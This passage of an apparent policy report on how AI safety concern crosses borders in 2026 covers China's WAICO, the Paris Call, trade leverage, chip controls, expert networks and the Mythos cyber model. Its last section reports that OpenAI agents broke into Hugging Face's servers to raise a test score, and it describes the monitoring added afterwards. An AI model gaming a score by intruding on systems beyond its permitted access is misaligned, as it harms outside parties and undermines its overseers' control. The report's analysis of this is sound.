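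Brazil was almost certainly a founder, though reports differ, mainly because China published few names. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) names only Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan, Russia and Indonesia besides China. Zol FM's *China impulsa la gobernanza global de la IA* notes that the Russian agency Sputnik added Brazil, Cuba and Venezuela. The Next Web, drawing on Reuters, also includes Brazil, as does a partial list from TV BRICS that includes South Africa. *Brazil and China among founding members of international organisation for AI co-operation* (2026) comes from Forum Macao, a body that links China with Portuguese-speaking countries. No list contradicts these reports.

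India did not join the China-led AI group, and neither did any major Western democracy. India belongs instead to Pax Silica, an American-led group on semiconductors, as Starr (2026) pointed out in *Five Asean countries join China-led AI group*. Eight more countries, including Vietnam, Iran and Tanzania, signed the agreement on 30 and 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026).

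The new organisation is meant to promote cooperation and keep AI developing in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction". In its account of the agreement, the foreign ministry mentions no particular danger and no test for models. Xi's main offer was training. Hajdari reported that he pledged 5,000 places for developing countries over five years and presented the organisation as an answer to "the call of the Global South". An Asian diplomat told Reuters that China was presenting itself as the voice of countries "being left behind in the AI race". These members joined for access to AI, which the BRICS governments had also asked for in their statements.

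An organisation can take on work beyond its original purpose. Governments founded the International Atomic Energy Agency in 1957 largely to spread civilian nuclear technology, and most of its inspection work came after the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. WAICO has a treaty, a headquarters and members, which the summit series never had, and it could one day set common tests for models. But the nuclear agency gained its inspectors because the United States and the Soviet Union both wanted them, and the United States does not belong to WAICO.

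### The Paris Call

President Emmanuel Macron of France brought together about 50 heads of government, laboratory leaders and researchers on 9 November, some of them online. He wanted independent public assessments of advanced models, faster alerts about serious incidents, and accountability for developers, according to Open Magazine's *Macron Sets Out Three AI Safety Priorities* (2026). Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies signed the resulting Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. According to the text, published as the Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), no state, company or international organisation can manage the risks of frontier models alone.

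Neither the United States nor China signed the Paris Call. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft did, as did Mistral, the French developer that had argued against strict European obligations in 2023. According to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026), the companies promised mechanisms for shutting down their systems. The signatories also agreed to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate", but set no deadline and no common limit on risk. Google and Meta, which had signed the White House Accord six weeks earlier, did not sign.

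CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that the text was too weak. In September 2025 the group and its partners, including an American research centre founded by Stuart Russell at Berkeley, had organised a call for governments to agree on "red lines" for AI by the end of 2026. The companies that signed in Paris accepted some of what such groups ask for, but each can still decide when outside testing is appropriate.

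### A deadline from the United Nations

Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026) reports that on 23 November the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, asked countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight. He had been listening to American developers since at least June 2023. That month, two weeks after the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction, he said that the alarm was loudest among the people who had designed the technology. He also favoured an AI agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, an idea that OpenAI's leaders had published the month before. This is unusually direct evidence that American warnings reached the head of an international organisation.

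Member states have been slower. In the 2024 Global Digital Compact, they promised a scientific panel on AI and a regular dialogue on governing it, and the signatories in Paris repeated the promise in 2025. At a UN dialogue in July 2026, American officials argued that heavy regulation would stifle breakthroughs, while Chinese officials described their country's cheap open-source models as a public good, as The Next Web reported. The officials talked more about who should benefit from AI than about how to stop a dangerous model.

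Guterres can set a deadline but cannot enforce it. A majority in the General Assembly could adopt a framework, but its resolutions on such matters do not bind states. The Security Council can bind them, but the United States and China can each veto its decisions. No government has accepted the deadline, and Guterres will pass it to his successor when he leaves office at the end of December 2026.

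### Four points of comparison

The table compares the main texts on the points that would matter most to an American advocate. For the Shanghai organisation and the two leaders' agreements, it shows what the governments have made public.

| Text | Named risks | Outside testing | Deadline | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, 2023 | Catastrophic harm through misuse or loss of control | Calls for safety testing, without specifying who does it | None | None |
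| Seoul ministers, 2024 | Help with weapons; models that evade oversight | Governments to promote external evaluations | Threshold proposals before the Paris summit | None |
| Paris summit, 2025 | False or manipulated information | None for frontier models | None | None |
| Delhi, 2026 | None | Shared tools, for voluntary use | None | None |
| Trump and Xi, autumn 2026 | AI incidents; military action without a human | None | None | None |
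| Shanghai organisation, July 2026 | None | None | None | None |
| Paris Call, November 2026 | Frontier risks that cross borders; serious incidents | "Where appropriate" | None | None |
| Guterres's request, November 2026 | AI risks in general | Independent oversight | One year | Left to member states |

The last column lists no penalties, which is normal for diplomatic declarations and does not by itself make them useless. Governments often agree on general language before they accept duties, as they did on climate change. On AI, however, the language became less specific after Seoul, and the one deadline ministers set themselves passed without a result in the next summit's text.

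### Transmission or a vacancy

Events in 2023 support the idea that diplomacy can pass concern from one country to another. Company leaders warned Sunak, who called a summit where China, India and Brazil signed a text about catastrophic harm that they probably would not have written on their own. The American government helped, since it was then asking developers to report on their most powerful models, and its diplomats were saying roughly the same thing as American advocates.

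After January 2025, other governments took over parts of the work. France and Britain have pursued testing and incident alerts, partly because they fear attacks and partly because each wants to lead. China has offered other countries training, cheap models and a say in decisions. Most of these efforts would probably exist without the 2026 campaign. By then, Guterres had favoured an international agency for three years, and China's proposal was a year old.

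The Paris Call is harder to classify. Two American laboratories signed Macron's text while the US government did not, so American concern reached it without going through Washington. Its provision on outside testing also resembles Amodei's September proposal. But a company may sign a weak text to avoid a stronger one, and Macron had European reasons for wanting independent assessments, which EU rules already encourage.

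Neither explanation produces a commitment that would restrain a frontier developer. A government will usually make such a commitment only if its main rival does too, and only the American president can offer Xi that exchange. Private advocates and middle-sized states can only prepare the terms, as Cochran and Velikhov did with their seismic stations.

Britain could draft terms when it chairs the G20 in 2027. The group includes the United States, China, India and Brazil, and it works by consensus. A requirement for outside testing would need the agreement of Trump, who opposes global rules, and of several governments that value access to AI more than limits on it. They could easily approve the requirement after adding the words "where appropriate", which would let each government decide when testing was needed.

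## Can markets carry safety rules across borders?

A hospital in Recife that subscribes to an American AI model also gets the safeguards the developer built in, although no Brazilian law or international agreement requires them. Trade can therefore make AI safer abroad without changing any government's policy. Trade can also work against regulation, because a government with a large market can threaten tariffs on countries whose rules it dislikes.

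### When a company applies one rule everywhere

Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, coined the term "Brussels effect" in 2012. The effect is de facto when companies apply an EU rule worldwide, and de jure when other governments copy the rule, as Brazil's senators did in their AI bill.

According to Bradford, the de facto effect needs a large market, a capable regulator and strict rules. Companies must also find it hard to take their business away from the regulated market, and hard to supply that market separately from the rest of the world. *Brussels effect or experimentalism?* calls these two conditions "inelasticity" and "non-divisibility".

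Non-divisibility comes down to a comparison of profits, which Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, set out for AI companies. In simplified form, a company that stays in Europe will use the European standard everywhere if

D > R + C

D is the yearly cost of maintaining a separate, laxer version for other markets. It includes duplicate engineering, working out which customers are in Europe, and meeting other countries' rules. R is the extra revenue the laxer version would earn outside Europe, and C is the compliance spending it would avoid there.

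Suppose a developer earns $10 billion a year outside Europe. The table covers two hypothetical European rules. One requires the developer to remove from its training data any instructions for growing dangerous viruses, and the other requires it to pay staff to review risky conversations.

| Yearly amounts outside Europe | Rule on training data | Rule on staff review |
|---|---|---|
| D, cost of a separate version | $1,200 million | $20 million |
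| R, extra revenue from the laxer version | $300 million | $100 million |
| C, compliance spending avoided | $50 million | $400 million |
| R + C | $350 million | $500 million |
| Cheaper choice | One version | Two versions |

The rule on training data spreads because a laxer version of the model would need its own training run. Siegmann and Anderljung call this "early forking", meaning that the earlier in development two versions have to diverge, the more it costs to keep both. The review rule doesn't spread, because the developer can switch the reviews off for customers elsewhere. Similarly, when European rules on driver assistance changed in 2018, Tesla limited its Autopilot in Europe through a software update and left its cars in other countries as they were.

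A European rule requiring testing before release would only partly spread to other countries. Once the developer has tested a model for Europe, it can use the results everywhere at no extra cost. But it could still launch the model elsewhere while European customers wait, so Indians might use it before anyone had finished testing it. A staggered launch costs very little, and if the new model raised revenue outside Europe by 10%, launching there a month early would be worth about $83 million.

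The power to block a release has even less effect abroad, since a European ban removes a model only from Europe. A pause in training would have the widest effect of the advocates' demands, because an untrained model can't be sold in any country.

### What has happened since 2022

Siegmann and Anderljung expected a de facto effect from parts of the EU's AI Act, then still a proposal. They estimated Europe's share of the world AI market at 15% or more, enough to keep large companies from leaving. They thought the effect most likely for products such as medical devices and software for managing workers, and possible for general-purpose models if compliance required changes to training. Their main precedent was the EU's data protection law. One study had found that 58% of popular websites gave American users the right both to erase their data and to take it elsewhere.

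The evidence since then is mixed. Euronews' *How the EU AI Act is reshaping company rules* (2026) reported that the Thomson Reuters Foundation had analysed disclosures from 2,973 companies and found that 47% of those citing the AI Act had their headquarters outside the EU. The foundation called the effect visible but "not yet broad-based". Even that may overstate the effect, because a company can cite a law in its annual report without changing what it sells in India. The Brussels Times' *Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?* reported that some American firms had responded to earlier European digital rules by making Europe-only versions of their products.

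The best test of the forecast has not happened yet, because the EU has postponed its rules for high-risk systems. Its duties for the most capable models already apply, and some of the tests they call for would be useful in any country. But the leading American laboratories were already testing whether their models could help with biological weapons before the EU's AI Act required anything of them, so the Act is only part of the reason for this testing.

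### American safeguards abroad

Siegmann and Anderljung considered a "Washington effect" unlikely because they did not expect American law to be stricter than European law. They were right about federal statutes, but their inequality applies equally to safeguards that a company adopts voluntarily or under a weak rule at home. Developers teach a model to refuse dangerous requests during training, so giving Brazilians a more permissive model would mean maintaining another version. The same is true of the company controls in the White House Accord, since a laboratory that finds and fixes a dangerous ability before release has fixed it for its Indian customers too.

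American rules are also much harder for a Californian developer to escape than European ones, because it can leave the European market but its staff and most of its computers are in the United States. If an American review covers every release of a model, the developer cannot avoid it by launching first in India.

Global markets may be the quickest way for American advocates to protect people abroad. A safeguard they win from a few companies reaches users in India within weeks, while India's consultation paper on an AI law is already a month late. But those users have no say in what the developer tests for and no remedy if it later weakens the safeguard. They also depend on decisions in Washington. When the Commerce Department barred foreigners from two Anthropic models in June 2026, Indian customers lost access to both the models and their safeguards.

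### Switching to Chinese models

Customers outside a regulated market can often buy products that don't follow its rules. Siegmann and Anderljung therefore expected demand for EU-compliant AI to be much more sensitive to price and quality outside Europe than within it. American safeguards face the same problem in India and Brazil, where anyone can download a Chinese open-weight model and remove its protections.

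How much this matters depends on how good the Chinese models are. The AI Index's 2.7% gap for March 2026 came from Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. Hajdari gives the underlying gap as 39 points, between Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and China's Dola-Seed 2.0. Under the usual formula for such ratings, people would prefer the American model's answer about 56% of the time. The 2.7% figure means little because the rating scale has no natural zero, so adding 1,000 points to every model's score would shrink the percentage without changing any votes.

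The March figure also covered Chinese models of every kind, while the leak concerns open-weight ones. Stanford HAI put the best closed model 3.3% ahead of the best open-weight model that month, up from 0.5% in August 2024. By October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap between the two countries' top models at around 3%.

A lag in time is easier to interpret. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) takes the scores of open-weight models on an index designed for comparisons over time and finds when a publicly available closed model first scored as high. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, with a score of 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led with 368. An earlier Claude model had reached Kimi's score 93 days before, so Kimi was about three months behind. The best American open-weight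 model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

The lag grows between releases. Kimi was only 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November. Raschka also counted only models the public could use, so the laboratories' internal models may be further ahead.

Other estimates are longer. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* cites a Mozilla report that put Chinese open-weight models about four months behind and described them as far cheaper to use. In *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, Ahmed (2026) warned in late November that the gap might reach nine months because of chip controls, China's still-developing domestic chips and a crackdown on distillation (training a model on the output of a better one).

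Many customers don't need the best model. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judged that two Chinese models, Kimi K3 and GLM 5.3, could do many of the coding and agent tasks behind Anthropic's rapid growth. They reported that Fireworks, a company that runs open models for customers, was processing more than 40 trillion tokens (short pieces of text) a day, twice the volume OpenAI had handled for outside developers at the end of March. In *China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership*, Williams (2026) warned that the American bet on frontier models could be losing ground to cheaper open models.

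Competition of this kind can reverse the inequality. In the invented example, a laxer version earned $300 million more outside Europe, so the developer kept one strict version. Suppose instead that customers who disliked the restrictions could easily switch to a Chinese model, so the strict version earned $1.5 billion less than a laxer one. R + C would then be $1.55 billion, more than the $1.2 billion cost of a separate version, and the developer would sell a laxer model abroad or lobby against the rule at home.

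Most customers would switch to save money and would hardly notice the safeguards, but a criminal who wants help with hacking has the strongest reason to look for a model without them. Safeguards against misuse are therefore weakest against the people they are meant to stop. With a lag of three months, they still give banks and software companies about that long to find and fix the weaknesses that a new American model can exploit before an open-weight model can too.

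Customers' choices matter less for the risk of losing control of a model, because a model can escape during an internal test. Only rules for the developer's own laboratory would reduce that danger, and American rules of this kind do not apply to Moonshot.

### Tariffs against digital rules

Siegmann and Anderljung also described "conditionality", in which a government uses trade rules or economic pressure to make others adopt its standards. They thought Europe was unlikely to do this with AI. The United States has since used economic pressure to make other governments drop digital rules.

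Brazil is the clearest case. Section 301 of the US Trade Act of 1974 allows the US government to retaliate against foreign practices it finds unreasonable and harmful to American commerce. The US Trade Representative's office (USTR) opened an investigation of Brazil in July 2025, ruled against it on 1 June 2026 and imposed a 25% tariff on certain Brazilian goods on 15 July. USTR (2026) gave six grounds, including digital trade, ethanol and illegal deforestation. Trade Representative Jamieson Greer accused Brazil of punishing American technology companies "for refusing to censor political speech".

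The digital findings concerned orders to remove content from social media and favourable treatment of Pix, the central bank's instant payment system, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Office of the United States Trade Representative determined content removal orders* (2026). The findings did not cover Brazil's AI bill, though American companies wanted Washington to watch it. In comments on the case, CCIA (2026) listed "burdensome AI regulation" among the Brazilian barriers that it said deserved attention but that the ruling had not addressed.

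American companies had also complained about Brazil's data protection law, which supplied parts of the AI bill. The Congressional Research Service's *Section 301 Investigation into Brazil’s Acts, Policies, and Practices* notes that several annual American trade reports had called the law a barrier. Brazil's government denied that its practices put American companies at a disadvantage.

Countries that copy European technology rules can now draw complaints from the United States. In March 2026, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Warns Brazil's Proposed Digital Platform Legislation Would Harm Consumers* (2026) called Brazil's bill on large digital platforms discriminatory. In July, twenty members of Congress asked U.S. Trade Representative Jamieson Greer to raise the bill in any trade talks. Their letter, published in Office of Rep. Adrian Smith's *Smith Leads Effort to Address Brazil's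 Discriminatory Digital Regulations* (2026), objected that Brazil would "intentionally replicate" the EU's law on digital markets. A country that wants to borrow European AI rules now has to consider whether Washington will object to those too.

On 25 November Greer proposed a further 10% tariff on Brazilian aircraft and higher duties on sugar. He said these would "help bring Brazil to the table", according to Xinhua's *U.S. proposes new tariffs on Brazilian imports* (2026). Xinhua's *Brazil expresses indignation over proposed new U.S. tariffs* (2026) reports Brazil's reply that the United States was trying to change Brazilian rules on Pix and digital commerce, and that Brazil would not yield. Eight days later the Chamber of Deputies passed the platforms bill. American pressure may even have made the bill easier to defend as a matter of national pride. A hearing on the new tariffs is due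 on 14 January 2027.

South Korea, which depends on the United States for defence as well as exports, conceded more, but not on frontier AI. In a joint statement in November 2025, it promised that its rules on digital services, including platform regulation, would not discriminate against American companies. Its AI law still came into force two months later, with the duties for the largest models intact. India's concession did not involve frontier AI either. In April 2025, while trying to avoid American tariffs, it abolished its 6% tax on foreign companies' online advertising revenue.

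Washington often imposes tariffs for reasons unrelated to digital rules. In November 2026, USTR (2026) ruled against 14 economies over excess manufacturing capacity. Williams (2026), in *US Section 301 Tariffs on Asia Explained, Up to 35%*, reports that 12 of them are in Asia and that the proposed tariffs run from 15% to 40%. A government facing a tariff of that size has good reason to avoid a second dispute, so it might be more cautious about an AI law even if no American official has mentioned one.

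Europe may already have been more cautious for this reason. After the European Commission proposed to delay parts of the AI Act, Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, said that relief from steel and aluminium tariffs would depend on further digital reforms. CEPA's *Is the Brussels Effect Fading* calls this influence a "Washington Pull", but also attributes the delay to Europe's wish for more innovation. European companies wanted the delay too, so Lutnick's demand cannot fully explain it.

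### Chips as leverage

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Almost every frontier developer wants those chips, so Washington could in principle allow sales only to buyers who meet safety terms. If an Indian data centre operator agreed to report very large training runs and admit inspectors, Washington might let it buy 50,000 chips, which would be worth more to the operator than anything private advocates could offer.

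The Biden administration came close to such a system in January 2025, when it issued a rule that would have capped chip sales to most countries, including India and Brazil, but let approved data-centre operators buy more if they met security standards. Those standards dealt with theft and smuggling and did not require testing models for dangerous abilities. The Trump administration withdrew the rule that May.

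Washington has since used its chip policy mainly to stay ahead of China and to win customers for American technology. When it tightened export controls again in November 2026, it did not offer to relax them in exchange for Chinese safety tests. Such an offer would be hard to make credible, because Chinese officials would expect the controls to return as soon as their laboratories caught up.

The controls can still improve or weaken safety. If they widen the gap from three months to nine, as Ahmed thinks possible, safeguards on American models will give defenders three times as long. But Hajdari reported that many Chinese laboratories lack the computing power for extensive safety training and have concentrated on capability. A laboratory with too few chips may cut safety work first and then publish the model for everyone to download.

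### Influence on policy or a substitute for it

When a safeguard arrives inside a product, no foreign government has changed its mind, so this isn't policy diffusion in the usual sense. The safeguard may even make such a change less likely. An Indian minister who knows that American companies test their models has less reason to pay for Indian tests, just as a country can rely on another's drug regulator.

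Companies may lobby foreign governments to adopt rules they already follow, because a developer that bears the cost of a rule gains if its competitors have to bear it too. Siegmann and Anderljung found this pattern common for American and Californian regulation, especially on the environment, but documented for only one European scheme. American AI labs have a similar motive to ask India and Brazil for mandatory tests that would also apply to the Chinese developer Moonshot. Indian and Brazilian officials would have some reason to suspect the labs of wanting to keep out a cheaper rival.

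The US government uses tariffs to try to influence policy, but so far they have worked against regulation. They don't show how much power American advocates have, only that advocates have to compete with the government.

India or Brazil could instead use its own market, by requiring test results from any company that sells a frontier model, American or Chinese, to its banks, hospitals or government offices. This would cost American developers little, because they could submit reports they had already written for Washington or Brussels. In *Beyond the ‘Brussels effect’*, Kamath and Teevan want the EU to develop digital standards jointly with India, Brazil and Japan, which would make it easier for each to accept the others' tests. A rule covering sales to large buyers would still not stop individuals from downloading untested models.

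## Do shared research and shared incidents change minds abroad?

Research and accidents can change what a minister believes about AI, while a tariff can make the minister drop a rule without changing that belief. Governments saw plenty of research and accidents in 2026, so we can compare what they did after each.

### Experts who advise several governments

Political scientists call a cross-border group of influential experts an "epistemic community". Haas (1992) defined it as a network of professionals with recognised expertise and an authoritative claim to knowledge that policymakers need. Its members share values, beliefs about the causes of a problem, standards for judging evidence, and a policy aim.

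Experts gain influence when a government does not understand a problem well enough to know its own interests and asks them for advice. If officials in several countries hear the same explanation, they may choose compatible policies. The experts' influence lasts longer if they get posts in ministries or international bodies. Adler (1992), in *The emergence of cooperation*, credited a community of American experts with a key role in creating the shared understanding behind nuclear arms control.

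Haas also concluded that experts influence the form of a policy, but that the distribution of power still strongly affects how far states follow their advice. A study in the collection, on post-war economic planning, found that experts could agree only on matters removed from political fights. For AI, this suggests that experts will have more say over how to test a model than over whether to stop training one.

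AI safety researchers only partly fit the definition. Many share fears and policy aims, but they lack agreed standards for judging how near the danger is. Ya-Qin Zhang, a computer scientist at Tsinghua University in Beijing, expects truly autonomous general AI to take 15 to 20 years, according to Concordia AI. Jack Clark of Anthropic thinks AI will probably create its own successor by the end of 2028. These are different milestones, but a minister who listened to both men would get very different ideas of how soon to act.

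### The scientists' dialogues

Zhang belongs to the International Dialogues on AI Safety, the group that comes closest to an epistemic community. Its other members include Bengio, Hinton and Andrew Yao, according to Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*. The group first met near Oxford in 2023 and has since met in Beijing, Venice and Shanghai.

In Beijing in March 2024, IDAIS scientists proposed "red lines" for AI systems, which should not copy or improve themselves without human approval, seek power, deceive their developers, or help with weapons or serious cyberattacks. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), from their Venice meeting that September, asks states to support AI safety institutes, prepare for emergencies and fund research into independent ways of verifying safety claims. A year later in Shanghai, the scientists focused on misalignment,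 meaning AI systems that pursue goals their developers did not intend (IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*).

The Beijing statement is the most interesting case for tracing influence. Six months later, China's standards committee TC260 published its first framework, which included a scenario of an AI that copies itself and gathers resources. The timing and content are consistent with influence, and the dialogues included Chinese scientists whom officials consult. But the scenario was already more than a decade old, so TC260's drafters could have found it elsewhere.

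### A report without recommendations

The *International AI Safety Report* involved a much wider group. Governments commissioned it at the Bletchley summit in 2023, and Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) published the second edition in February. More than 100 experts contributed, and an advisory panel had nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations, including China, India, Brazil and the EU but not the United States. Britain's AI Security Institute supplied the secretariat and a Canadian professor chaired the work, so a foreign ministry that relies on the report is hardly following an American campaign.

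The report sorts risks into malicious use, malfunctions (which include loss of control) and systemic risks, such as effects on jobs. Its second edition drops bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage to focus on dangers that arise at the frontier. That leaves more room for the subjects American advocates care about, but it makes the report less useful to Brazilian deputies, whose AI bill is mostly about the dropped subjects.

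Bengio and colleagues make no policy recommendations. That probably helps to keep so many governments involved, but it makes the report less persuasive, because a minister can accept everything in it and still do nothing. The scientists in the dialogues can tell governments what to do because they speak only for themselves.

India's IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, wrote one of the forewords. He highlighted model evaluations, thresholds for dangerous capabilities and "if-then" commitments, in which a developer promises a certain precaution if a model shows a certain ability. He also asked for fair access to computing power and data. He wrote the foreword before he wanted a general AI law. When he described such a law in October, he used little of the experts' vocabulary and did not propose thresholds.

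### Institutes and laboratories

Governments have also built institutions for this kind of research. An international network of AI safety institutes began work in San Francisco in November 2024 with ten members, including the United States, Britain, the EU, Japan and South Korea. India, China and Brazil were not among them. The members have tested models together in several languages, which helps them check whether their methods give the same answers.

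A small example from Japan suggests how the institutes' findings spread. Kashiwa City (2026), a municipality near Tokyo, posted an official notice about Anthropic's Mythos model that cites a safety institute's evaluation of it in a footnote. The footnote referred local officials to evidence about a model they could not have tested themselves.

It is easier to agree on research than on restraint, because shared research doesn't require anyone to give up a model. For example, Singapore AISI's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes secure testing facilities and methods for assessing the risk of losing control of AI among its shared priorities.

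Chinese institutions launched a counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association, at the Paris summit in February 2025 (Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19*, 2025). The Carnegie Endowment traced it to a small group of Chinese scientists who had worried about AI safety since the late 2010s and took part in foreign meetings and statements. As Haas would expect of such a group, they created an institution that could preserve their influence. That July the association hosted the first plenary on AI safety at the Shanghai conference, where the head of a state-linked think tank warned that AI could help people make weapons of mass destruction (Concordia AI's *Special Edition*).

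At about the same time, the state-backed Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI, the Beijing safety group, published a framework for managing frontier risks. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* describes the lab's accompanying tests as building on the best international practice. The framework has "red lines" that a model must not cross and "yellow lines" that serve as early warnings. A model that crosses a yellow line needs stronger safeguards before its developer can continue.

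The people behind this framework are the best-documented link between international research and Chinese standards. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI was in the writing group for Bengio's report. The lab's director, Zhou Bowen, chairs TC260's working group on AI safety. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*, he and Bengio took part in Concordia AI's forum at the Shanghai conference in July 2026, where recursive self-improvement was one of the topics. About eight weeks later, TC260 warned of it in its third framework. Anthropic's June essay and Chinese companies' own plans had also made the idea familiar, so the forum was only one possible source.

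Chinese developers have been slower to act on such research. Seventeen companies endorsed a set of safety commitments in the winter of 2024–25, but DeepSeek, one of the best known, was missing from a second round in July 2025. AI Frontiers found that none of the Chinese signatories to the Seoul summit's commitments had fulfilled them, though companies elsewhere also had a mixed record. In autumn 2026, Concordia AI reported a new safety department at ByteDance, a staged release of the model GLM-5.3 and limits on the Kimi model's use for cyberattacks. By then the developers' models could do serious damage, which is a simpler explanation for their caution than the pledges of 2024.

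### What the policy texts borrowed

The international reports probably did not supply the structure of TC260's framework, since the committee did not obviously cite them or copy their categories. It uses its own scheme, which sorts risks into those inherent in the technology, those that arise from its use, and secondary effects on society. The document's table of contents lists no bibliography. The drafters share scenarios with foreign scientists but organize them within a Chinese framework.

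Chinese scientists also help officials interpret these texts. China Daily reported that Wang Yingchun, a researcher at Shanghai AI Lab, explained the second framework on the internet regulator's website. He wrote that it was meant to protect national security, social stability and, in language similar to that of American open letters, humanity's long-term survival.

A Chinese safety benchmark comes closer to the international categories. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry, updated the benchmark in February 2026. Concordia AI reported that the update added a section on frontier safety covering deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields. However, CAICT's plans for the first half of the year covered only some of the new risks. Another Chinese report, from a major state-affiliated think tank, helps explain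 the hesitation. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*, the think tank accepted the scientists' view that advanced AI might escape control but gave the risk a medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely to happen soon.

In India, the voluntary guidelines of 2025 use several of the same headings as Bengio's report, but the central bank's rules of 2026 draw mainly on cybersecurity. In its advisory on AI-accelerated cyber threats, the Reserve Bank of India tells banks to assume that attackers may already be inside their systems and to repair software flaws faster. According to KPMG's *RBI advisory on AI-ACT&RS* (2026), banks must treat an AI agent with access to their systems as a privileged user, give it as little access as possible and log what it does. They also need a way for staff to override AI that deals with customers. Following these instructions would make a bank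 safer against a rogue agent, but "assume breach" was common cybersecurity advice long before anyone worried about language models.

### Mythos and the bank supervisors

The central bank wrote that advisory after the American company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. Because of the model's hacking ability, Anthropic gave it only to selected organisations to use for defence. Regulators were responding to that demonstrated ability and to the company's warning, since nobody had attacked a bank with the model.

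Central banks moved quickly. By 16 April, Bank of England governor Andrew Bailey had said that Anthropic might have "found a way to crack the whole cyber risk world open", according to GARP (2026), a professional body for risk managers. On 22 April, Asia Insurance Post's *RBI in talks with global regulators, banks to review Mythos risks* (2026) reported that India's central bank was discussing Mythos with foreign regulators and Indian lenders. Tech Observer named the Federal Reserve and the Bank of England among those regulators.

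India's finance minister, Nirmala Sitharaman, and Vaishnaw then called the banks to a meeting. News On AIR's *Finance Minister Nirmala Sitharaman, IT Minister Ashwini Vaishnaw chair meeting* (2026) reported on 24 April that she had described the threat as unprecedented and told banks to report suspicious activity immediately. The central bank sent its advisory to commercial banks on 27 April and to payment companies on 1 June. The national computer emergency team issued a high-severity warning in April (OECD's *India's CERT-In Issues High-Severity Warning on AI-Driven Cyber Threats* (2026)). By late May the software companies Infosys and Tata Consultancy Services were checking their products for flaws that Mythos could exploit, according to Bloomberg Government's *Mythos Risk Prompts India to Test for Financial Software Flaws* (2026).

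European officials reacted similarly. In April the European Commission drew attention to the security implications (IAPP), and the European Central Bank asked banks to review their defences (Index.vn). Germany's banking regulator set up a department for targeted inspections in May (GMT8 Press). Some of this would have happened anyway. Survey data in Central Banking's *Busting Mythos* showed that AI was already among risk managers' main worries.

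China's position was different because Anthropic does not sell to Chinese companies. On 17 April China Electronics News (2026), a trade newspaper, called Mythos both a pressure and an opportunity, since it would speed up the growth of Chinese security products. The clearest official effect was on diplomacy. On 7 May a reporter asked the foreign ministry about possible AI talks with Washington, and the spokesman had no information to give. Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?* considered even the question significant, because AI safety had been missing from the two countries' public agenda since their Geneva meeting in May 2024. ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* also linked the return of AI safety to that agenda with Mythos.

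Brazil is harder to judge because its central bank has had cybersecurity rules for banks since 2018, so supervisors could have asked about Mythos privately under existing powers. But deputies in Congress missed both of their May dates for voting on the AI bill, so alarm about Mythos did not speed up Brazil's main AI law.

In India, the concern spread more visibly through bank supervisors than through AI scientists. Central banks already had staff who knew one another, legal authority over the companies at risk and a habit of sharing warnings. Bailey also chairs the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators from many countries. One study in Haas's collection examined bank regulators as an expert group distinct from a true epistemic community. The Mythos case suggests that such a group can still spread a concern very quickly.

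The choice of experts also influenced the response. According to Outlook Business, the International Monetary Fund treated Mythos as a danger to financial stability and recommended supervision and coordination. So Indian regulators asked how to protect banks. An adviser from the scientists' dialogues might have asked whether anyone should be building such models.

Bengio's report discussed AI-assisted cyberattacks in February, with a foreword by the Indian minister who met the banks in April. The central bank issued its advisory within three weeks of the Mythos announcement. News of a specific model with a known ability prompted regulators to act, which the report's survey of the evidence had not done.

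### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI's models broke into the servers of a real company, Hugging Face, to get a better score on a test.

Experts disagreed more about what to do next than about what had happened. Redwood Research, an outside group that OpenAI brought in, judged that the agents were chasing a score rather than pursuing a longer-term scheme, according to Nolan. If so, better training and monitoring might be enough. OpenAI added monitoring that alerts staff within 30 minutes and pauses the work if they cannot resolve the problem in that time. But the laboratory staff who signed the July statement saw the incident as a reason to prepare for slowing the whole industry.

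Supporters of open models drew another lesson from the breach, that open models can help defenders. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, to investigate the breach after safeguards had stopped American models from helping, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The model's developer, Z.ai, promoted the more capable GLM-5.3 in August by saying that an open world "must also have an open shield". It also admitted that it could not control how people changed the model after downloading it. An official in Beijing or Brasília could thus hear the same break-in used to argue both for restraint and for Chinese open-weight models.

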